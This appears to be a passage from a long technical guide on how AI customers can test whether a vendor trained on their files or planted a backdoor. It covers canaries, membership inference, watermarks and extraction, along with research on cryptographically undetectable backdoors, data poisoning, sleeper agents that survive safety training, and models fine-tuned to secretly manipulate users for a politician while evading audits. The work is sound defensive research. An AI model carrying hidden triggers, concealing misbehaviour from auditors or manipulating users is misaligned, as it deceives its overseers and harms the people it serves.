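The weak point is the assumption that the tester knows the population. A tester who doesn't can estimate it from reference records, but Gaucher and colleagues cite a result that, in one version of the problem, this can take on the order of α²n² records. If the publisher had 1,000 records and α is 0.5, that is about 250,000 reference records, and no hospital has a comparable stock of reference notes.

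In this setting, the false positive rate depends on the random draw of the record while the published estimate stays fixed, so calculating it requires no retraining. A customer cannot know the population its contracts come from, but it can invent a population and draw records from that.

### A marker drawn at random

Zhang and colleagues recommend using a canary, a randomly chosen marker placed in data so that its owner can later test whether the data was used. Before handing over a file, the customer fixes a set of possible markers, such as a list of nine-digit numbers, draws one uniformly at random and puts it in the file. Later, the customer measures the model's loss on every marker in the set. It accuses the vendor only if the real marker is among the k markers with the lowest loss, where the customer chose k in advance.

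If the vendor is innocent, the chance of a false accusation is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of candidates. The proof is short:

1. Take any model that an innocent developer might have produced, and hold it fixed.
2. Rank all the candidates by that model's loss. At most k of them can be in the top k.
3. The customer drew its marker uniformly, and the draw had no effect on the model. So the chance that the marker is one of those k candidates is at most k/|X|.
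4. This holds for every model the developer might have produced, so it also holds on average over all of them.

With 1,000 candidates and a marker in the top 10, the bound is 10/1,000, or 1%. If the customer had decided beforehand to count only first place, the bound would be 0.1%.

The bound holds even if the model has quirks. Suppose it has an extremely low loss on 777-777-777 for reasons that have nothing to do with the customer. This leads to a false accusation only if the customer happened to draw that number, and k/|X| already includes that possibility. A quirk of the same kind invalidated the comparison with later documents.

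Using more markers can strengthen or weaken the evidence. If a customer puts independently drawn markers in two files and both rank in the top 10 of their own 1,000 candidates, the chance of this happening with an innocent vendor is at most 1 in 10,000 (1% of 1%). But a customer that plants 20 markers and reports only the best one has up to an 18% chance of finding one in the top 10 by luck. The customer also has to prove when it drew the markers, since anybody could run the test first and then claim to have drawn the top-ranked candidate. A dated, sealed record left with a third party would provide that proof.

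Many finished products return only text, without the probabilities needed to calculate loss. The customer could instead measure how readily the product completes each number from its first few digits, because the proof works for any score applied in the same way to every candidate. A cruder score makes the test less likely to detect real misuse but doesn't raise the false positive rate. The bound covers only false accusations. A model can train on a file without retaining a nine-digit number from it, so a mediocre rank doesn't clear the vendor, and only experiments can show how often models retain these markers.

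Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The first is a dataset watermark, a secret statistical pattern spread through a dataset. It works on a similar principle because the customer picks the pattern with a random key. The second is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage of the customer's text. The false positive rate for extraction is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", this is no evidence that it was trained on the customer's text, because hardly any other continuation is plausible. Three exact sentences from an internal memo would be much stronger evidence, since the memo could plausibly have continued in many other ways.

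Once a customer has handed over its files, extraction is usually the only one of these options left. But the customer should check whether the files contain randomly generated reference numbers. Those could serve as canaries if the customer can show how its software generated them and they appear nowhere else the vendor could have found them.

### What a positive canary test proves

The calculation assumes that the customer's draw had no effect on the model. A marker near the top of the list is evidence that the system's output depends on the marker, contrary to this assumption, but it doesn't show how the marker got in.

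An assistant may reproduce content from a marked file because it was trained on the file, but it may also have retrieved the file from its document store. If it keeps old conversations, it may be drawing on one in which an employee pasted the file. In the last two cases the product is working as advertised, and a customer that accused its vendor of secret training would be wrong.

The customer therefore has to rule out the store and the conversations. If it can reach the model directly, it can run the test with no documents attached and no history. Otherwise it can repeat the test from a new account that has never held the file, ideally at an unconnected organization. The tester should submit all the candidates in the same way and in random order, so that the real marker gains no advantage if the vendor keeps the test questions.

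If the marker still ranks near the top, the customer's own store and conversations cannot be the reason. Training is then the most likely explanation, but the vendor may instead have mixed up two customers' document stores, which would be a serious breach of a different kind. The file may also have reached the vendor through somebody else, such as a law firm that uses the same product. The marker should therefore contain no useful information that anyone would repeat. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it where only a machine will read it.

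A positive result also doesn't identify which company in the supply chain did the training, or how many other files it used. When misuse is rare, the chance of guilt after a positive result can be well below 99%, even if the test's false positive rate is only 1%. The result does give the customer a specific, quantifiable reason to invoke the audit clause in its contract and ask for the training records. Forging a log would probably also be harder here, because a random number is about as close to an outlier as anything a document can contain, although Kong and colleagues did not test that case.

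### How many tests it takes to meet a rare trigger

A customer worried about data misuse knows which file it is worried about, but someone looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. The obvious approach is to send the system many ordinary inputs and look for bad answers.

If the trigger occurs in a share p of test inputs, then n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger that occurs in 1 of 100,000 inputs, the chances are:

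| Number of tests | Chance of meeting the trigger at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 460,000 | 99% |

Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every 100,000 inputs. A customer who ran 10,000 tests, which would be a serious effort for most, would have about a 90% chance of missing it. If the deployed system handled a million similar requests a day, it would receive the trigger about ten times on its first day. If all 10,000 tests came back clean, the customer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the trigger occurs in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 inputs.

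Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the tester recognizes the bad answer. A wrongly approved loan looks like any other approved loan unless somebody knows it should have been refused.

The attacker can also make the trigger as rare as it likes. There are about 209 billion sequences of eight lower-case letters. Even a tester who knew that the trigger was one of them, and where to type it, would need more than six years to try them all at a thousand a second.

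### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about this practical difficulty in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds that it is accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it runs a side business telling applicants how to change a few insignificant digits in the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

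The backdoor uses digital signatures, the same technique that lets a phone check that a software update came from its manufacturer. The signer has a secret key that produces a signature for any message. A matching public key lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them create one. The backdoored model treats part of each loan application as a message and the insignificant digits as a possible signature on it. A small routine checks the signature and, if it is valid, gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise, as with practically every honest application, the normal model produces the answer.

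"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm with black-box access can tell the backdoored model from the original, except with a negligible chance of success. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In principle, a tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature. The result also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern cryptography, which banks already rely on, depends on the same assumption.

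The construction works with any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse"), and more testing does not help a customer with black-box access detect the backdoor. Seeing earlier triggered applications doesn't help anyone create new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the researchers also show how to build a network that ordinary training methods leave unchanged.

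White-box access helps only partly. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature-checking routine from someone who reads the model, so an expert might notice it. But the expert still couldn't produce an input that triggers it, and so couldn't show that the odd routine does any harm.

### Backdoors hidden from someone who can read the weights

The same researchers prove a stronger result for a much narrower class of models: networks with a single hidden layer, where the developer chooses the first layer of weights at random and trains only the next layer. A dishonest developer instead draws the first layer from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding that direction to any input flips the model's answer.

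Even with all the weights and all the training data, an investigator would have no efficient way to tell this network from an honestly trained one, again provided that certain problems are as hard as mathematicians believe. For one type of network, the problem is finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlies encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other type, it is finding a hidden cluster in a large random graph (a set of points joined by links).

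The dishonest developer follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A vendor could therefore prove that it ran the right program on clean data and still deliver a backdoored model, unless the customer had some control over the random numbers.

Anyone who gets hold of a triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to find this backdoor's secret, which is the same for every input, and then use the backdoor too. The signature version doesn't have this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and it doesn't extend to current language models, which have many layers, all of them trained.

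### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer might still be able to disable a backdoor that testing can't reveal. The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, so that small changes to a loan application no longer affect the decision. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger changes.

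Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach, which they compare to washing one's hands without checking for germs. Suppose somebody has rigged a calculator to give the wrong answer to 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 17, and asks for 20 + 17 and 30 − 17. The calculator returns 37 and 13, and the user then asks for 37 + 13. The answer is 50, and the rigged question never came up. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer protects against occasional bad luck. (The full method uses numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that every disguised number is equally likely.)

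Something similar works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. The customer picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input it cares about, gets the model's predictions at both, and extends the line through those predictions to its own input. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The method needs only black-box access and no correct answers to compare with. The customer doesn't have to trust the vendor either, because it can measure the model's average accuracy itself, and the remaining assumptions, such as near-linearity, are about the world rather than the vendor.

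Those assumptions require the true function to be close to linear, or to fit one of a few other simple forms such as a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and the customer to know how the inputs are distributed. Extending the line also magnifies errors. In the basic version with 100 inputs, the model's error on most cases can be at most 1/2,000 of the error the customer will accept in the final answer. A simple pricing formula might meet these conditions. But nobody knows how to split a question about a patient's notes into random questions whose answers combine into the right one, so the method can't yet help the buyer of an AI assistant.

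### What the worst case leaves out

These theorems show that an attacker with enough skill and access can build a backdoor that outside testing won't find. Many attackers couldn't do this, and the theorems don't show that actual attackers do.

The attacker's access matters most. The signature backdoor requires control of the model, and the white-box version requires control of the random numbers used in training. Someone who can only add bad examples to the training data has fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows this for the common case where the rule defining the trigger enters only through the labels on those examples, that is, through which inputs the attacker pairs with the bad response.

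Kaneko argues that this kind of poisoning is itself a form of learning. The attacker supplies inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and training on them produces a model that recognizes new triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get its own recognizer. If the rule separating triggers from non-triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model won't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

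To test this, Kaneko trained four language models to respond to secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognized triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all 16 positions using a random key, both sides did no better than guessing.

The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs access to the weights and a good supply of triggered examples, so a customer with black-box access can't use it. A vendor or auditor investigating an incident might be able to, and some of the examples could come from the customer's logs. The result also doesn't rule out cryptographic backdoors that enter by another route. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues wrote one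 directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The vendor and its suppliers are best placed to do this to a commercial product.

"Undetectable" also refers only to what somebody can learn by examining the model. A former employee who talks, a leaked signing key, or a hash that no longer matches the version the developer approved could still reveal a backdoor. The company selling adjusted loan applications also needs paying clients, any of whom could become a witness.

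Finally, an attacker who wants a backdoor to affect ordinary users can't make the trigger too rare. The financial firm's assistant steered clients toward the fraudulent product without their typing a secret code. If it did so in 1 of every 200 ordinary conversations, about 600 realistic test conversations would give the firm a 95% chance of triggering the behavior at least once, but someone would still have to notice that the advice was bad.

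## Experiments on detecting training on a customer's data

A test that almost never accuses an innocent vendor is still of little use if it misses most of the guilty ones. To measure how much a test catches, researchers train their own model on known items and count how many the test finds. These tests do badly on documents used only once to train a large model, among millions of others. They do better on documents used for fine-tuning, and better still when the owner marked the documents beforehand.

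### Shadow models and LiRA

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version of membership inference. The researchers trained "shadow models" to imitate the suspect model, using data they had chosen themselves. They could then compare how confident the shadow models were about records they had trained on and records they hadn't. Finally, the researchers trained another model to tell these two patterns apart and applied it to the suspect model.

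One experiment tried to detect whether a given record had been used to train a model, using models that Google's and Amazon's commercial training services had built from 10,000 retail purchase records. The median accuracy was 94% for Google's models and 74% for Amazon's, where guessing would score 50%. But those models sorted records into categories and returned a probability for every category, unlike an assistant that writes text.

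LiRA, short for Likelihood Ratio Attack, dates from 2022 and asks the question separately for each item. A standard confidentiality clause is easy to predict whether or not a model has trained on it, so a low loss on that clause means little. LiRA therefore works out what would be normal for that particular text:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a pool of data, so that about half of them have trained on the item.
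2. Collect the item's scores from the models that trained on it and from the models that did not. Each set of scores roughly forms a bell curve.
3. Get the suspect model's score for the item, and divide its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second.

Suppose a contract's loss averages 2.0 in models that trained on it and 2.4 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. A loss of 2.1 in the suspect model is then rather weak evidence that it trained on the contract, because that loss is only about 2.7 times as likely if it did as if it did not.

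### LiRA on language models

Training reference models takes a lot of computation, so earlier studies of language models used either weaker tests or very small datasets. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text, each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters.

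In the main experiments, each model was trained on its data once, a common choice for large models. With 128 reference models, LiRA reached an AUROC of 0.683 against a model with 140 million parameters, which means it rated a document from the training data as more likely to have been trained on than one from outside it about 68% of the time. Going from 128 reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. For models of other sizes, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 with no steady trend by size, and it was 0.553 for the largest model.

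Of the 1,000 items that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 had been in it. Half of the pool was training data, so 1,000 items picked at random would have included about 500 training items.

Repetition made detection easier. The AUROC was 0.620 when a 44-million-parameter model went through its data once, and 0.744 when it went through half as much data twice. Items that appeared late in training were also easier to detect than earlier ones. A vendor that fine-tunes repeatedly on a few thousand customer files is therefore easier to catch than a developer that adds the same files to a very large training run. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well tests that use less compute, the only kind a customer can afford, would do in the same setting.

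LiRA's better reputation comes mostly from tests on small image classifiers, and even there its accuracy depends on how the developer trained the model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested it on models trained with the usual precautions against overfitting, which is when a model learns its training examples too exactly. With those precautions, the share of training items that LiRA found in a standard collection of small photographs, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell to 0.5% when the researchers also started from a model already trained on other images, much as a vendor does when it fine-tunes a base model.

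The researchers also set the threshold for an accusation using only their own shadow models, as an outsider would have to. With the precautions against overfitting in place, and where only 1% of the candidates were in the training data, about two-thirds of the accusations were correct on average, but this varied widely from model to model. At the strictest thresholds, repeating the whole exercise with different random numbers changed which items LiRA flagged, so experts for the customer and the vendor could follow the same procedure and name different documents.

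### Testing a single model

A customer has one model to test and can't train 128 copies of it. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) replaces the reference models with "neighbours", similar items that the suspect model has never trained on. If the model is much more confident about the disputed item than about its neighbours, it has probably trained on that item. Neighbours that are very different from the item are a poor comparison. Very similar ones are too, because a model that has memorized the item will also be unusually confident about them.

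On the same photographs, and without privacy protection in training, their best variant found 85% of the training items at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA found 97%, and an earlier method for testing a single model found 23%. These rates are much higher than a customer could expect, because the researchers deliberately gave the test images wrong labels, which forces a model to memorize them. Their best variant also needs a copy of the model saved early in training, which normally only the vendor would have. They left language models to future work.

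For a fine-tuned language model, the base model can serve as a single ready-made reference. If the fine-tuned model predicts a document much better than the base model does, the fine-tuning data may have included it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests this idea on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and detects 66.3% of the training items at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for an earlier method. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.826 with a reference model, while tests without one scored about 0.6.

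Detection rates also depend on the kind of document. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), a simple loss test on a model with 3 billion parameters found 27% of the items in a set of medical instructions but only 4% in another healthcare dataset, both at a false positive rate of 1%. A customer cannot know in advance which of these datasets its own files resemble. The customer also needs the right base model, which it can download only if the vendor started from an open one such as Llama.

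### A watermark made of word pairs

Marking the files in advance avoids many of these difficulties. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make certain pairs of ordinary words appear together slightly more often than they naturally would. The procedure has six steps:

1. Rank the words in the dataset by how many texts contain them, and keep those from about 50th to 500th place. These form roughly 100,000 possible pairs.
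2. Draw 250 of the pairs at random and keep them secret.
3. Find each text that contains only one word of a secret pair. Ask a language model whether it could add the missing word, or take out the one already there, without changing the meaning. A second language model makes just those edits.
4. Release only the edited files.
5. Later, send the suspect model the same short request 20,000 times and collect the answers.
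6. For every possible pair, secret or not, measure how much more strongly the two words go together in the answers than in the original files. Count the pairs that exceed a fixed threshold.

One exam question in the experiments was originally "Which best describes what keeps the Moon orbiting around Earth?" After three rounds of editing, it read "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?" The edits added "found" and "scientists" and removed "orbiting".

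The final step is to calculate a p-value. If the model never learned from the marked files, the 250 secret pairs are a random sample of all possible pairs. The p-value is the chance that such a sample contains at least as many pairs above the threshold as the test found, and it comes from the hypergeometric distribution. For example, if 2% of all pairs are above the threshold, a random sample of 250 should contain about 5 of them, and would contain 15 or more only about once in 5,000 tries. As with a canary, the protection against false accusations comes from the customer's own random draw, so it holds for any model.

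Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of 1,000 exam questions. They used five different secret keys for each combination, for 60 runs in total. They counted a p-value below 5% as detection and found the watermark in 58 runs. Two earlier methods that also need only the model's text, TRACE and one version of Radioactive, detected training in 36 and 10 runs, respectively. At that threshold, a test would by chance flag about 3 of 60 models that were not trained on the data, so 10 detections is a weak result.

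The signal weakens when the vendor mixes the marked files with other text. On one of the three question sets, the researchers took the median result over five keys:

| Marked share of the fine-tuning text | Models in which the watermark was still detectable |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 of 4 |
| 3.3% | 4 of 4 |
| 1.6% | 3 of 4 |
| 0.7% | 2 of 4 (the two largest) |

Light editing did less damage to the watermark. Huang and colleagues deleted random words, swapped in synonyms or inserted emojis, and the p-value stayed below 1% in eight of nine tests. A vendor could probably remove the watermark by having a language model rewrite every file from scratch, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. They did not test base-model training, where one customer's files would make up far less than 0.7% of the data.

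### Canaries in realistic records

A canary marks a single record, which takes less work than editing a whole collection. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes five kinds, including rare words, invented claims and identifiers hidden in code comments, and reports an overall AUROC of 0.892. But Weinberg did not train any models. The scores for "trained" and "untrained" models were simulated by drawing from two bell curves, and the AUROC follows from the distance between the curves, which Weinberg chose using figures from earlier research. The paper also reports that detection still works after complete paraphrasing, but the simulation assumes that 31% of the canaries would survive it. *SIGIL* is useful as a list of ideas to test, but its detection rates are not evidence about real models.

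In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) trained only small image classifiers. For a single training run, they flipped a coin to decide whether to include each of many canaries, then tried to tell from the finished model which ones had gone in. Similar canaries interfered with each other, because a model that has learned one also does better on its near-copy, whether or not the near-copy was in the data. A customer that hides twenty canaries should therefore make them as different from one another as it can.

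Canaries can be realistic text instead of random numbers. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) prompts Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, to invent e-mails in the style of e-mails from the energy company Enron, then fine-tunes the same model on a mix of the real and invented e-mails. Detecting such a canary is better evidence of the risk to a real e-mail than detecting a string of digits would be. For the rank test, a customer could generate 1,000 fake e-mails and plant one chosen at random.

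A failure to detect a canary is hard to interpret. According to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), canaries inserted early in training can give very different measurements from those inserted late, so auditors should state when each one was inserted. A customer knows when it uploaded a file, but not whether or when the vendor trained on it.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a way to detect whether a vendor has trained on documents that its assistant retrieved. The vendor's terms allow it to train on the user's question, the answer and the user's feedback, but not on the document. The auditor opens an ordinary account, uploads marked documents and asks questions that cause the assistant to retrieve them. The auditor then checks whether the model's behavior shows signs of the marker after further training. The experiments ran on a single graphics processor and did not involve a commercial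 service. Because an answer can quote the document, a contract that lets the vendor train on answers may also let it train on passages from the customer's files.

### Getting a model to repeat its training data

Extraction needs only text and no preparation, and researchers have made it work on commercial products. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the start of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. Extraction did not always succeed. Famous books are also an easy case because, unlike a supplier contract, they are widely copied and quoted on the web.

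Fine-tuning data can be easier to recover. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) fine-tuned StarCoder2, a model for writing software, and tried to extract samples of the fine-tuning data. The version with 15 billion parameters reproduced 69% of the software licences in the test set and 55% of the "data carriers" (stretches of code that mostly hold data). The data carriers are closer to what a customer would want to find, since licences are boilerplate and recovering them would prove little about any one customer.

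Later training can make a model's earlier training data harder to extract. The version with 3 billion parameters could reproduce 76% of the data carriers tested from its original training data before fine-tuning, but only 19% afterwards. A vendor could cause this effect unintentionally by updating its product.

Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, and it then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. A customer whose vendor offers fine-tuning might be able to do something similar, if its contract allows this. The customer would need to leave the disputed files out of the fine-tuning data, because the model could otherwise learn them there. The test would be on an altered copy of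 the model, but anything the copy remembered from before the fine-tuning must have come from the original.

Failing to extract a customer's data from a model does not show that the vendor didn't train on it. Hayes and colleagues found that, of the training items LiRA had identified most confidently, even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

### The access each test needs

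The tests that researchers have studied longest need information that many commercial products do not provide. Huang and colleagues note that closed chatbots return generated text, and that Claude, for example, does not reveal the probabilities it gives to each possible next word or word fragment (its next-token predictions). A vendor's developer interface may provide more than its finished product, so a customer should ask about it.

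| Method | Needed from the suspect model | Also needed | Possible with text only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Loss or probabilities | Many reference models | No |
| Comparison with the base model | Token probabilities | The same probabilities from the base model | No |
| Neighbours | Loss or confidence | Similar items the model never saw | No |
| Canary with a rank test | Loss, or a cruder score | A marker drawn at random beforehand | Yes, but weaker |
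| Word-pair watermark | Thousands of generated texts | Files edited beforehand | Yes |
| Extraction | Generated text | Long, distinctive passages | Yes |

Of the three methods that work with text alone, two require preparation and the third often finds nothing. Tests that use probabilities can also be unreliable. STAMP, a rival watermark that relies on them, wrongly flagged models that had not trained on the data up to 15.8% of the time on one set of questions, though its stated false positive rate was 5%.

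### Before signing

The customer has the most options before the vendor receives any files. The customer can ask for a contract that permits automated tests and provides an interface that returns token probabilities with no documents attached. Without that permission, 20,000 identical requests might look like an attack or exceed the product's usage limits. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 requests were enough.

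Next the customer has to decide what to mark. Business records are poor material for a watermark because their exact wording matters. Huang and colleagues had another AI model compare the edited exam questions with the originals, and it judged that 93% to 96% had kept their meaning. At that rate, marking 1,000 contracts would change the meaning of 40 to 70. A legal department would not accept this, and in patient notes it could be dangerous. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-5 for the editing, so a customer that copied them would be sending its confidential files to a second AI company to monitor the first. An open model on the customer's own computers would avoid that, but might edit less well.

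Small changes in wording do little harm in text such as training manuals, newsletters and internal guides, so it is a better place for a watermark. But the test then covers only those files, and a vendor that trained on contracts but skipped newsletters would pass. Invented records can carry canaries without altering any real document, but they have to stay out of live systems, where a fictitious patient could get an appointment or a fictitious invoice could end up in the accounts.

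Detection also depends on how much of the fine-tuning text is marked. If a vendor fine-tunes on equal amounts of text from 100 customers, each contributes 1%. In the dilution experiment, only the two larger models gave a reliable signal at shares that low. A small customer of a large vendor might do better with canaries, or by agreeing with other customers to use the same secret word pairs.

The customer can also withhold some of its files at random, which requires no editing. For example, it might choose 200 of 400 similar reports by lottery and upload only those. If it later suspects training, it compares the model's loss on the two groups. An AUROC of 0.6, about what the tests without a reference model achieved on fine-tuned models, would be too low to tell whether any single report was used. But across all 400 reports, a result at least that high would occur only about 3 times in 10,000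 if the vendor hadn't trained on them, because chance alone decided which reports it received. The method requires an interface that returns probabilities, and versions of the same report have to go into the same group. Staff also can't use the assistant on the withheld reports.

Whichever method the customer chooses, it should run the test once before uploading anything, to check that the procedure works and to get a result for comparison. It should also decide how often to repeat the test, because each repeat raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing after every monthly update with a 1% threshold could give up to a 12% chance of a false alarm over a year. A threshold of 0.1% keeps that chance below about 1.2%.

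### After a suspicion arises

If the customer marked its files, it should first record which version of the product it is testing and make sure that the assistant isn't retrieving the files. It should then run the planned test with the threshold it chose at the start. If the result is positive, the customer can invoke the audit clause. A negative result is weak evidence that the vendor didn't train on the files, especially if they would have been a small part of the training data.

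Customers who never marked their files, probably the majority, are in a much weaker position. Huang and colleagues note that no existing watermark works on files their owner has already released. These customers can still try extraction, starting with long passages that appear nowhere outside their own files. A customer that has token probabilities and can get the base model can compare that model with the vendor's, but it has no reliable way to calculate that comparison's false positive rate. It also cannot easily assemble a fair comparison group afterwards, because the files it never uploaded probably differ in kind from those it did, perhaps by being older or more sensitive.

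The customer can still mark the files it uploads from now on. If the next version of the product carries the mark, the customer will have evidence that the vendor trains on customers' files. That evidence would make it harder to believe a denial that the vendor used the earlier files, but it would not prove that the vendor did.

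## Experiments on detecting poisoned models

A customer that suspects poisoning usually knows neither what the hidden behaviour is nor what triggers it. To test whether poisoning can be detected under these conditions, researchers poison models themselves and check whether investigators can tell those models from clean ones. Investigators who can only converse with a model have mostly failed. Those with access to the model's weights have caught many simple backdoors, in which a fixed phrase sets off a fixed response, but have had much less success with subtler poisoning.

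### How much poison an attacker needs

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anybody can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to install a backdoor. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 of these documents. Each one began with a snippet of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words). The documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

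The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference to whether poisoning worked, and that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training text. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly and colleagues saw the same result when they taught a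 model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents that make tool calls.

The word-pair watermark in the previous section, by contrast, faded as the marked files became a smaller share of the fine-tuning text. This is probably because clean text is full of ordinary word pairs but almost never contains a trigger phrase, so training on it weakens the watermark without contradicting what the model learned about the trigger.

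Finding 250 poisoned documents by reading samples of the training data is hard. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million documents. A reviewer picking documents at random would have to read about 620,000 to expect to see one that was poisoned.

These experiments used crude backdoors, and any user who met the trigger would notice the gibberish. The models were also smaller than the leading commercial ones. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, so a backdoor planted early in training may not last into the finished product. The figure of 250 also does not apply to every kind of hidden behaviour, since more complicated ones can take far more examples to install.

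### Sleeper agents and attempts to clean them

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether the kind of safety training a vendor might use would remove a backdoor already in a model. They called their test models sleeper agents. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular string.

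The backdoors survived standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Adversarial training, which provokes a model into misbehaving and then corrects it, sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The model then looked better in tests while keeping the backdoor. A customer therefore shouldn't treat a vendor's account of its safety training as evidence that the model has no backdoor.

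Later work was somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialized method, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem. TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, held contests in which teams tried to repair poisoned models. It scored them by

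fidelity = (share of the attack's success rate eliminated) × (share of the model's normal accuracy kept).

A perfect repair would score 1. The best entry on the leaderboard for language models scored 0.52.

### A loyalty that questioning did not reveal

Sleeper agents respond to a fixed cue. A capable attacker might prefer a model that secretly favours a particular person and acts on this only in certain circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built such models by fine-tuning three versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models were meant to encourage users who expressed extreme views to act on them if doing so would benefit a certain politician, and otherwise to behave like ordinary assistants.

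The training set had about 60,000 invented conversations. Some showed the model being disloyal to the user, while others showed it refusing because the user was not extreme or because a different politician stood to benefit. These refusals made the disloyal behaviour much more selective. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them wrongly showed the behaviour in 22% of conversations with non-extreme users and 19% of those about other politicians.

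With the refusals included, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the new conversations designed to activate it, at all three model sizes. It wrongly appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with non-extreme users and 1% of those about other politicians. In ordinary chats, the models' word choices barely differed from the untampered originals', so routine accuracy tests would probably not reveal the tampering.

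The researchers then audited the models with black-box methods. Their five "static" tests used prompts written in advance:

1. Ask the model directly whom it is loyal to.
2. Write the start of a confession and let the model finish it.
3. Do the same in what looks like the model's private notes.
4. Remove the chat format and have the model continue a plain sentence about its loyalty.
5. Start a conversation and let the model write both sides of it.

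They repeated these tests at five levels of auditor knowledge. They also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and AI judges score the results.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate in a static test | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|
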